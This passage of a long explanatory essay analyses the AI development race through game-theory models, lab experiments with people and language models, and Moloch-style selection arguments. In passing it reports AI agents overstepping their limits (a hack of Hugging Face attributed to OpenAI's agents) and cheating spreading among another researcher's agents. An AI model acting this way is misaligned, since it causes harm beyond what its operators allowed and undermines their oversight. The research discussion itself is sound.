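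Several writers think the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates when building superintelligence alone is worthwhile. It assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds it, and that a side that builds it alone either wins or causes a disaster. Building alone is then worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below W / (W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad a disaster would be. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By this formula, the boundary is 50% if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good,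 and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, according to the post, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero". A leader who believes the risk is 15% would be in a prisoner's dilemma if he thought a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, and in a stag hunt if he thought it would be nine times as bad as that. Calling the race a prisoner's dilemma therefore assumes something about how much its leaders would mind a catastrophe, and people who call it that seldom defend the assumption.

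The post also finds that fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. This holds if both sides agree to stop, because then no one loses. It can fail if they agree only to slow down, as the supporters of pacing propose, because someone still wins in the end. Suppose that in the two-lab example the risk from a lone racer is 40%, so that racing alone is worth 20. If losing is worth 0, slowing down together is worth 42.5 and neither lab wants to break the agreement. But if the winner would dominate the loser, so that losing is worth −100, slowing down together is worth −5 and both labs would rather race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post quotes, worries that being months behind could mean being behind for good. If he is right, an agreement to slow down needs either enforcement or some promise about how the winner will treat the loser.

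Real competitors are also rarely evenly matched. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states, one ahead of the other, and vary how much harm losing control of superintelligence would do. When the harm is small, both race, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly even. When the harm is very large, both pause. In between, they find the stag hunt and a lopsided case in which the leader pauses because it would probably win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to each other than the United States is to China, so on this model the two companies would find restraint harder than the two countries, other things being equal. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium between states is still limited, but that it grows as more people come to fear a loss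 of control.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion. He argues that the size of a disaster does not deter anyone, because it would hit the winner and the loser alike. Suppose a lab's rival is racing and the risk of disaster is 95% whether or not the lab joins in. The lab's expected payoff is −95 if it slows down. If it races, the payoff is the same −95 plus 2.5 for the 5% chance of an even share of the prize. The expected loss from disaster is the same either way, so racing is better however terrible the disaster would be.

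The two-lab example led to the opposite conclusion at a 95% risk only because the second racer raised the risk from 90%. Much therefore depends on whether one more racer adds danger when others are racing anyway. A company about to match what its rivals have already released may add very little, in which case Tan's argument is strong. The argument is much weaker before the others have committed to racing, because Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. He notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the choice before a race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

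### Chess players at a checkers tournament

These games show what would be in a competitor's interest, which may not be what the competitor does. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has made this point against the arms-race story for several years. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares the AI companies to chess champions playing hard at a tournament where all the prizes are for checkers. She argues that the companies' speed does not prove that building AI fast is good for them, just as the champions' effort does not prove that chess is how to win.

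Grace thinks the difference matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on everyone else and giving up on agreements, on the grounds that rivals supposedly have too much to gain from racing. Both justifications hold only if racing really benefits the racer. She compares the alternative to a group of cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can get one. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city has no reason to want the biggest one just because other cities are pulling theirs in.

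On the forum LessWrong, readers of *AI as a Trojan horse race* objected that a Trojan horse ruins only the city that takes it in, while a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could ruin their competitors too. One reader suggested that the cities should be districts inside a single wall. This correction is sound, and it brings back Tan's problem, since staying out of the race does not keep a city safe. But it does not show that joining the race would make anyone safer.

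Grace had earlier worked through similar games in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In her ordinary arms race, weapons cost 1 and the better-armed side takes 10 from the other, so each side should always build. If building also carries a 50% chance of destroying everything, each side should build only if the other does. In another of her models, the best choice was to put everything into safety, even though unsafe AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival was putting all its effort into speed, and the rival's victory would be somewhat worse than one's own. Safety was the better choice because half of that work also made the rival's AI safer. She calls such models flawed and sensitive to their assumptions, and concludes from them only that it is far from obvious whether going faster helps.

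One reply to Grace is that competitors disagree about the risk, and one optimist can be enough to start a race. Suppose that one lab believes the risks are 20% and 30%, and the other believes they are 60% and 70%. The optimist thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. The pessimist would slow down if the optimist did too, but it knows the optimist will race and correctly judges that racing is in its own interest as well. It then expects −55, instead of the 42.5 it would expect if both slowed down. Only a lab that thought the danger extreme would slow down alone.

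Labs may also disagree about whose AI is dangerous. Writing in Time in 2023, Grace pictured a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. Suppose each lab puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it races alone and 60% if its rival does. If both race, each puts the risk at 30% if it wins and 70% if it loses. By its own estimates, each lab then gets 60 from racing alone, −60 if its rival races alone and −15 if both race. Each lab sees a prisoner's dilemma, although each also believes that its rival is likely to cause a catastrophe. Both have a reason to race as they see it, even though at most one of them can be right about being the safer lab.

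Their leaders may also want things that the rest of the world does not. Grace observes that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal. A reader of the 2026 post on the prisoner's dilemma added that someone who hopes AI will cure ageing might live more or less indefinitely if it arrives soon, but die if it arrives late. Few of the models include what such a person would lose from a slowdown.

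### An early list of what makes cooperation easier

Well before the present race, three researchers at OpenAI treated these payoffs as something to change. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) worried that companies would invest too little in safety because time spent on it could make them fall behind. They counted a company as cooperating if it kept up an acceptable level of work on safety, even if it was still trying to build the best product. They left open whether AI companies would face a collective action problem.

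They identified five things that make a company more willing to cooperate: confidence that the others will too, a large gain if everyone does, a small loss if the others do not, little to gain by cheating, and a bad result for everyone if no one cooperates. If p is the chance that a rival cooperates, a company should cooperate when

p × (both cooperate) + (1 − p) × (cooperating alone) > p × (cheating alone) + (1 − p) × (both cheat)

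With the stag-hunt numbers above, where the risks are 60% and 70%, a lab should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 7% chance that its rival will. If losing the race carries a penalty of 100 instead of zero, the game is still a stag hunt, but the lab must be about 67% sure that its rival will slow down.

The formula also shows how a penalty can change the game. In the prisoner's dilemma with risks of 20% and 30%, fining each lab 20 for racing would create a stag hunt, because racing alone would then be worth 40, less than the 42.5 from slowing down together. With a fine of 30, slowing down would be best whatever the rival does. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the other way round. Reliable inspections might be enough for labs in a stag hunt, whereas labs in a prisoner's dilemma would also need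 to face a penalty for racing.

Askell and colleagues suggested that regulators, courts and customers keep drug companies from racing to the bottom on safety by making unsafe products expensive. They expected cooperation on AI to be harder if the leading companies were close together or disagreed about the risks, and by 2026 both were true. They were also wary of cooperation among companies, because a price war is a collective action problem for sellers but benefits buyers. They cited the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plants inspect each other, as one example of successful self-regulation. They thought it may have worked better than a similar scheme in the chemical industry because a government regulator backed it and could punish plants that fell short.

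## Mathematical models of a race to a dangerous technology, and experiments that test them

The two labs in the earlier example could only race or slow down, and they chose once. Real developers decide how much testing to give up for speed, and they watch their rivals and change course. Several mathematical models include such choices, and one explains why a race can continue even when every competitor would gain from slowing down. Researchers have also paid people to play a simple race game and had language models play it.

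### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a model that many later ones build on. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

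A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, which will seldom change who wins if capabilities range from 0 to 10. If μ is close to 0, capability hardly matters, and in equilibrium no one takes any precautions.

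How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, and neither knows any capability, not even its own, each thinks it has an even chance of winning. Giving up 0.1 of safety would raise a team's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but it would also add a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team was going to win anyway, which cancels the gain. Neither team benefits from reducing safety, so the chance of disaster is zero.

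If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the chance of disaster rises to 33%. A weak team can win only if its rival is even weaker, so it has little to lose by taking risks. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety level at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. A leader that is 0.3 ahead cuts its safety to 0.3. If it kept its safety at 0.4, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own to just under 0.1, and would do so because even a small chance of success is better than certain defeat. A leader that is more than 1 ahead can take full precautions without being overtaken, so it does. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is 42%.

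With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en) if no one knows any capability. If teams know only their own, a team with capability x chooses x/(en − e + 1). If all capabilities are public, a leader that is d ahead chooses d/e. Safety cannot go above 1, so a team takes full precautions whenever its formula gives a higher number. These formulas lead to the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
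|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

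The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. The other numbers determine whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's, as the bottom row of the table shows. Armstrong and colleagues thought that complete ignorance was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That assumption poorly describes companies that can compare their products with their rivals' every few weeks.

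### Luck, and the option of waiting

In the model above, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete, and a state's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, a 65% chance if m is 6, and near certainty if m is 100.

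Whether public information about capabilities makes the race safer depends on how much luck matters. Such information leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart and more if they learn they are close. When small leads decide the race, the added danger in close races outweighs the benefit in the others. When luck matters more, cutting corners gains a state little even in a close race, so public information makes the race safer. In one worked example, the switch comes at an m of 6. Even with more luck, the race is never safer when states know only their own capability than when they know nothing.

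Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases to illustrate the effect of information. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States could see that it was close behind, and it launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, but this did not set off a race because its rivals did not know how far behind they were. These cases fit the theory, but they differ in so many other ways that they are a weak test of it.

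In their model, the race also becomes more dangerous if the loser can cause a disaster too, for instance during its own tests. Each state's precautions then protect everyone but set back only that state in the race, so each state takes fewer of them.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. A state slightly behind a bitter enemy has a strong reason to deploy early, because if it waits, the leader will probably master the technology first. If it catches up, it has an even chance of mastering the technology first by waiting, so it becomes more careful. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. But if the enmity is only moderate, or the follower is too far behind to have much hope of success,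 the follower waits, and a close race is more dangerous.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make the race for it more dangerous. In one example, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have if its risk of causing a disaster is below about 17% per attempt. If the risk is slightly higher, the state that is behind can be willing to hold back. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from just above 17% to just below it brings that state back into the race and raises the total risk. Larger improvements eventually bring the total back down.

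### Two firms and a moving threshold

In all these models, the race ends when someone wins. But AI companies sell one system while they build the next, and they can speed up or slow down at any time. The model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh is closer to how these companies work.

Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, g, which is slower than full speed. The threshold stands for whatever makes AI safe to use, such as alignment research or the readiness of institutions. Both firms face a hazard only while the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold. The hazard is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and it can grow as capability rises further above the threshold.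 If the firms pause, the hazard remains until the threshold catches up with the technology they have already built.

Each firm's profits grow at a rate of a times its own speed minus b times its rival's speed, where a is larger than b. If both firms race, at speed 1, their profits grow at a − b. If both pace, meaning they move exactly at the threshold speed g, their profits grow at g(a − b). The firms discount future profits at rate r.

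Start both firms level, exactly at the threshold, and let the hazard above it be a constant h. For each unit of profit that a firm earns at the start, all its future profits are then worth

1 / (r − g(a − b)) if both pace for ever, and

1 / (r − (a − b) + h) if both race for ever.

The hazard works like extra discounting, since a firm will receive its future profits only if no disaster comes first. If r is 0.3, a − b is 0.2 and g is 0.5, pacing is worth 1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5, whatever the hazard. Racing is worth 6.67 if h is 0.05, 5 if h is 0.1 and 3.33 if h is 0.2. If time is measured in years, the chance of disaster in a year of racing is about 5% with a hazard of 0.05 and about 18% with a hazard of 0.2.

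These values show when the firms would prefer to pace together, but not whether either would slow down if it expected the other to race. That also depends on a. With an a of 0.5 and a b of 0.3, there are three regions:

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.67 | Racing only |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.33 | Racing or pacing |
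| 0.3 | 5 | 2.5 | Pacing only |

The boundaries between the regions depend on how much profit growth a firm loses by slowing down. A firm that drops from full speed to g makes less progress, which lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)a, or 0.25. If its rival slows down too, the rival's progress reduces the firm's profits more slowly, so each firm loses only (1 − g)(a − b), or 0.1, and both escape the hazard. If the hazard is below 0.1, the firms do not gain by slowing down, even together. If it is above 0.25, a firm at the threshold that is ahead gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing.

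When the hazard is between 0.1 and 0.25, slowing down is worthwhile for a firm only if the other does it too. At a hazard of 0.2, both firms would be better off pacing, with a payoff of 5 each instead of 3.33. But if each expects the other to race, both race, and neither gains by changing only its own speed. This is a stag hunt, and being able to change speed at any moment doesn't by itself get the firms out of the race. Both could truthfully say that they want to slow down but can't do it alone.

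In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with different numbers, one firm is slightly ahead and its rival races whatever happens. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, it ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed down. Even this small loss keeps the leader racing, because it does not expect slowing down to change what the rival does.

The firms also have no collective action problem when the hazard is 0.05. Both prefer racing, with its 5% yearly chance of disaster, because they count only their own lost profits. Other people whom the disaster would hurt might not. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted those people's losses would find it easier to pace. An agreement between the firms therefore doesn't guarantee safety, because they may accept much more risk than the public would.

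### What pacing asks of the leader

In the equilibrium where the firms pace, the leader slows down while the follower keeps racing until it catches up, and then they advance together. The leader gives up its lead, which few companies would welcome, because the follower will also slow down once it is level, making the race safer.

Pacing can also come too late. If the firms have already passed the threshold, they must pause until safety catches up, bearing the risk and forgoing growth while they wait. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.2, two level firms would pause if the wait were less than about 1.6 years. If it were longer, both would do better to keep racing, although they would have preferred to pace from the start. A voluntary slowdown is therefore more promising if AI has only just outrun safety than if safety is many years behind.

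Faster progress on safety shortens any wait and reduces the growth that firms give up when they slow down to move with the threshold. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries in the example would fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1. A hazard of 0.2 would then be high enough to rule out an equilibrium in which both firms always race.

This differs from the finding by Stafford and colleagues that safer technology can encourage recklessness because the two findings concern different kinds of improvement. Making each risky attempt less likely to end in disaster favours racing in both models. Raising the threshold faster lets a careful firm grow faster without taking risks. Safety research may do either, so its effect on a race depends on whether it mostly helps those who take risks or those who don't.

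### Models that rivals cannot see

In the models described so far, each firm can immediately see how fast the other is going. AI companies often use a system internally for some time before they release it, and their rivals may not know how good it is. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay, L, between building a capability and deploying it. Rivals see a capability only when the firm deploys it.

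To sustain pacing, each firm paces as long as everything it has seen suggests that its rival is pacing too, and if it ever discovers otherwise, it races from then on. The threat of a race keeps both firms slow. But a firm can race in secret for a time L before its rival finds out, and by then it has a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival can never make up. A longer delay increases this lead and makes the threat a weaker deterrent.

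With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.2, pacing can last if the delay is no more than about 4.6 years. At a hazard of 0.12, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit falls to about eight months. Pacing can last with any delay if the hazard is above 0.25, but cannot last even without a delay if the hazard is below 0.1. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when firms have only a little to gain from restraint.

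Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, that works inside the company. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing a rival's capability often makes the race more dangerous, but their teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so they can use the information only to judge how close the race is. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to catch a rival that breaks an agreement to slow down. Sharing this information could therefore be what makes such an agreement last, but publishing capabilities without one could make the race more dangerous.

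The mathematical model probably understates the danger of hidden AI models because it assumes that a capability is harmless until the firm deploys it. The Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's agents showed that internal systems can do damage before release, so a firm racing in secret may expose everyone to the hazard sooner than the model implies.

### Where the model is most open to attack

The model includes only two firms. This matters because the danger depends on whichever firm is furthest ahead. If OpenAI and Anthropic moved only as fast as safety allowed while a third company kept racing, that company would eventually pass them. The two would then lose profits and still face the danger. Their threat to start racing again might deter the third company, but only if it believed they would carry out the threat.

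Both firms in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast it is rising. No one can measure such a threshold for AI, and people who build the same systems disagree about how dangerous they are. If firms followed a rule of racing forever after any breach, an honest disagreement would be enough to start a race, because one firm might think it was still at the threshold while its rival thought that firm had passed it.

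In the model, the threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. In reality, companies fund much of the research on AI safety, and some of it requires experiments on advanced models. A pause might therefore slow safety research too, which would weaken the case for pacing. But the case would be stronger if firms moved staff from capabilities to safety, because that could raise the threshold faster.

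Finally, no firm in this model can win permanently. A firm that falls behind earns less profit but can always keep competing. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few months' lead could become permanent, the leader's potential gain from racing and the follower's potential loss are both much larger than in these formulas. A model in which one side can win permanently would suit a race between states better, while Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more realistic for companies that compete mainly for customers.

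### People playing the race

Equilibria describe what players would do if they understood their own interests and expected others to understand theirs. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a race game to see what they would actually do.

The players took part online in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied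 players split the prize.

The winner, but not the loser, might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% chance.

Over nine rounds, the average length implied by the rules, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each with the 10% cap, but only 27 with the 60% cap and 7 with the 90% cap. Yet one Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe. Even with the 90% cap, that move carried a 10% chance of a setback and raised the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. The rival could respond by choosing Unsafe too, unless the race ended first.

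Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely with the 90% cap than with the 60% cap, and they expected each person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time with both caps, and their choice of gamble had no clear connection with how they played. In a group with a 10% cap, added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so people did respond to risk to some extent.

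The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of switching by about 1.8. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

This could mean that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to the next, as cheating did among Vaid's agents, but some pairs may just have contained two reckless people. When the researchers used a different regression that allowed for such differences between pairs, the factor fell to about 1.3, which could be chance (p = 0.057). They also warn that their results do not show that one player's move caused the other's. A better test would have people play against a computer whose moves the experimenters had chosen at random.

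The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of a player's lead reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded each player's opening move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead seemed, if anything, to make another Unsafe move slightly more likely. The finding about the rival's last move is stronger, but even that came from a search made after the planned tests had failed.

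The experiment also leaves out the shared harm that makes the AI race most worrying. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in the mathematical models a disaster hurts everyone. Every player also had a rival, so the results cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Still, ordinary people with no company to defend, playing for a few pounds, chose the risky option more than half the time even when taking it in every round would almost certainly have cost a winner everything.

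### Language models playing the race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compares the people in the original experiment with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that played the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the researchers.

The AI models differed widely. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time, close to GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

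Each model's play also varied much less than people's. The researchers sorted all the games into eleven groups with similar sequences of moves, and people appeared in every group. Almost all of the two Claude models' games fell into just two groups, and in both, the two players began with Safe moves. Some of this difference comes from the design, which compared hundreds of different people with repeated runs of one model playing against itself.

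People and models also seemed to respond to different things. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next. It was almost useless for predicting GPT-5-nano's choices, for which the best predictor was the gap between the players. Two of the Gemini models and Claude Opus 5 responded mainly to the cap on risk. Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time with the lowest cap and almost never with the highest. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most like people in what it responded to, although it chose Unsafe much less often. Two players who choose Unsafe at similar overall rates may therefore be following different rules, and could behave very differently against a new rival.

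Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model suggests that more competitors will usually mean more danger. Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with that number, so this is weak evidence against the prediction.

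It is not clear how well the models understood the game, because sensible-looking moves don't prove that a player understands what is at stake. The researchers tested understanding in detail on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. A more capable model would probably do better.

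The instructions could also greatly change how a model played. In some races they described the company executive's attitude to risk, on a scale of six levels. With the same rules and prize, going from the most cautious level to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe moves by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For people, a measured taste for risk had made almost no difference. If companies hand more of their decisions to AI agents, the wording of the agents' instructions could affect how recklessly the companies compete as much as the rewards and dangers of the race do.

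## How competition replaces those who hold back

The players in those games and experiments chose how to play, but an industry can also become more reckless without anyone in it changing their mind, because its reckless companies grow faster and make up a larger share of it each year. Biologists call this selection. Cheetahs became fast without deciding to, because slower ones caught less food and left fewer cubs.

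Suppose that careful companies own half of an industry and grow by 5% a year, while careless ones own the other half and grow by 10%. No company ever changes its ways. If p is the careful companies' share this year, their share next year is

1.05p / (1.05p + 1.10(1 − p))

From one half, it falls to 48.8% after a year and keeps falling.

| Years | Careful companies' share | Growth of the whole industry |
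|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 39% | 8.1% |
| 20 | 28% | 8.6% |
| 50 | 9% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 10.0% |

The industry speeds up even though no company in it has sped up. Someone who saw only the industry's overall pace would probably conclude that managers had become greedier. Granovetter warned about this kind of mistake with crowds.

In this example, the careful companies still grow to more than eleven times their original size in 50 years. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) distinguishes two ways one group can outcompete another. The losers may run out of resources and die out, or they may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking. Even the second outcome would be bad in AI if, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on whoever is furthest ahead.

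### The god in the machine

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, made this kind of competition a common topic among people who worry about AI. The name comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which blames the miseries of modern life on Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed their children. Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone hates it. He doesn't think a demon does, but he finds the name useful because treating the system as an agent makes it obvious how little it resembles one. People who cite him as if Moloch wanted something therefore misread him.

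His multipolar trap begins when competitors for one thing find they can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who give it up prosper, and the others must do the same or, in a passage that Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* reproduces, be "outcompeted and replaced by the less scrupulous". Everyone ends up about as competitive as before, but without the thing they valued. Moontower Meta adds the local example of schools that moved the start of the year from late to early August to give pupils longer to prepare for the final tests. Once every school has done this, none will have an advantage and all will have lost the August holidays.

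In one of Alexander's own, more fanciful examples, everyone in a country must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone hates the system, but each person obeys it because they expect the others to.

Another example is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each making $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each makes $700. Then a farmer called Steve switches his off. He now makes $999 and the others make $699, so they start switching theirs off too. Once 400 farms have done so, Steve is down to $600 and the farmers who still filter are down to $300. He proposes a pact to run the filters, everyone signs except a man called Mike,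 and farmers start switching their filters off again.

Alexander also imagines rats on an island with so much food that they have time to make art. They multiply until there is barely enough to eat. Then a rat that gives up art to look for food leaves more young than one that keeps painting, and eventually the island has no artists. Coffee growers could face similar pressure if some of them used a cheap pesticide that their customers did not know was toxic. A grower who refused to use it would have higher costs and might go out of business.

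These traps share a name but work differently. Nobody in the electric-shock country gets ahead of anyone else by obeying, so that is a coordination failure in the strict sense, and a credible announcement that everyone will stop tomorrow might end it. The fish farmers are in the same position as Hardin's herdsmen. They see Steve's profits and copy him, but no farm has to close. A fine of more than $299 a month would stop them, just as a large enough fine would stop the two labs. Only the rats and the coffee growers face selection. Persuading one rat to go back to painting wouldn't help, because that rat would leave fewer young.

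### Four brakes, and what technology does to them

If such traps are everywhere, we would expect life to be much worse than it is. Alexander gives four reasons why it isn't. He calls the first three "bad" and the last one good.

The first reason is excess resources. The early rats could afford art because food was plentiful. The second is physical limits. A slave owner has to let his slaves rest, because otherwise they would soon be unable to work. The third is what Alexander calls utility maximisation, meaning that competitors often win by giving people what they want, as when companies please customers or politicians please voters. The fourth is coordination. Governments, guilds, friendships and religions all change their members' incentives.

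Alexander expects technology to weaken these limits on competition. Minds that could copy themselves would use up any surplus. Drugs and tracking devices would let slave owners push people harder. A plantation with robot pickers would no longer need to please its workers, and politicians with good enough propaganda could win votes without governing well. He grants that technology might help people coordinate, but thinks it will also create markets that no government can police. A superintelligence would have more power than everyone else combined, so nobody could make it keep an agreement.

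Although people now cite his essay as a warning about racing, his remedy is for humanity to build a superintelligence that shares human values and put it in charge of everything, so that no competition is left. Someone who accepts this has a reason to hurry, because a rival might otherwise build the first one.

### Selection at the next level up

Alexander had been reading Bostrom when he wrote the essay, and Bostrom's 2004 paper makes the evolutionary argument more soberly. Bostrom imagines uploads, which are human minds running on computers. They can copy themselves almost instantly, so their population soon grows faster than the economy and their incomes fall to subsistence. To save effort, some of them hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, then their decision-making. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient, so the rest outcompete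 them.

This competition could end in a rich and complicated society with no conscious beings in it. Slate Star Codex Abridged reproduces Alexander's comment that Bostrom "one-ups" him with this scenario, since Alexander had worried only about losing things like love, art and hobbies. Bostrom says there is no strong reason either to believe or to reject the assumption that evolution leads there by default. He is arguing against the comfortable belief that it leads somewhere good.

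Much of the paper discusses possible remedies. Trying to prevent ruthless competitors from arising would probably fail, because some people are already ruthless. Bostrom prefers to change which kind of competitor does best, for instance by taxing the ruthless and subsidising the rest. In the example with two kinds of company, a tax that cut the careless companies' growth from 10% to 4% would reverse the trend, but the careful companies would then need about 230 years to reach a 90% share.

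But whoever imposes the levy also has competitors. Bostrom argues that a country that gives up some economic growth for other values will lose ground to countries that don't, so selection now operates among countries too. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could control evolution permanently. This could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a self-enforcing moral code. American officials make a cruder version of his argument about countries when they say that limits on American companies would let China win the race.

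Bostrom also points out that competitors who expect to lose by holding back may stop holding back before they have lost anything. The careful companies in the example would take about 47 years to shrink to a tenth of the industry, but their boards can calculate that decline in advance. Selection may therefore affect the AI race mainly as a threat. In that case it works through people's choices after all, and depends on whether they are right about the threat.

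### Why technology can seem to drive itself

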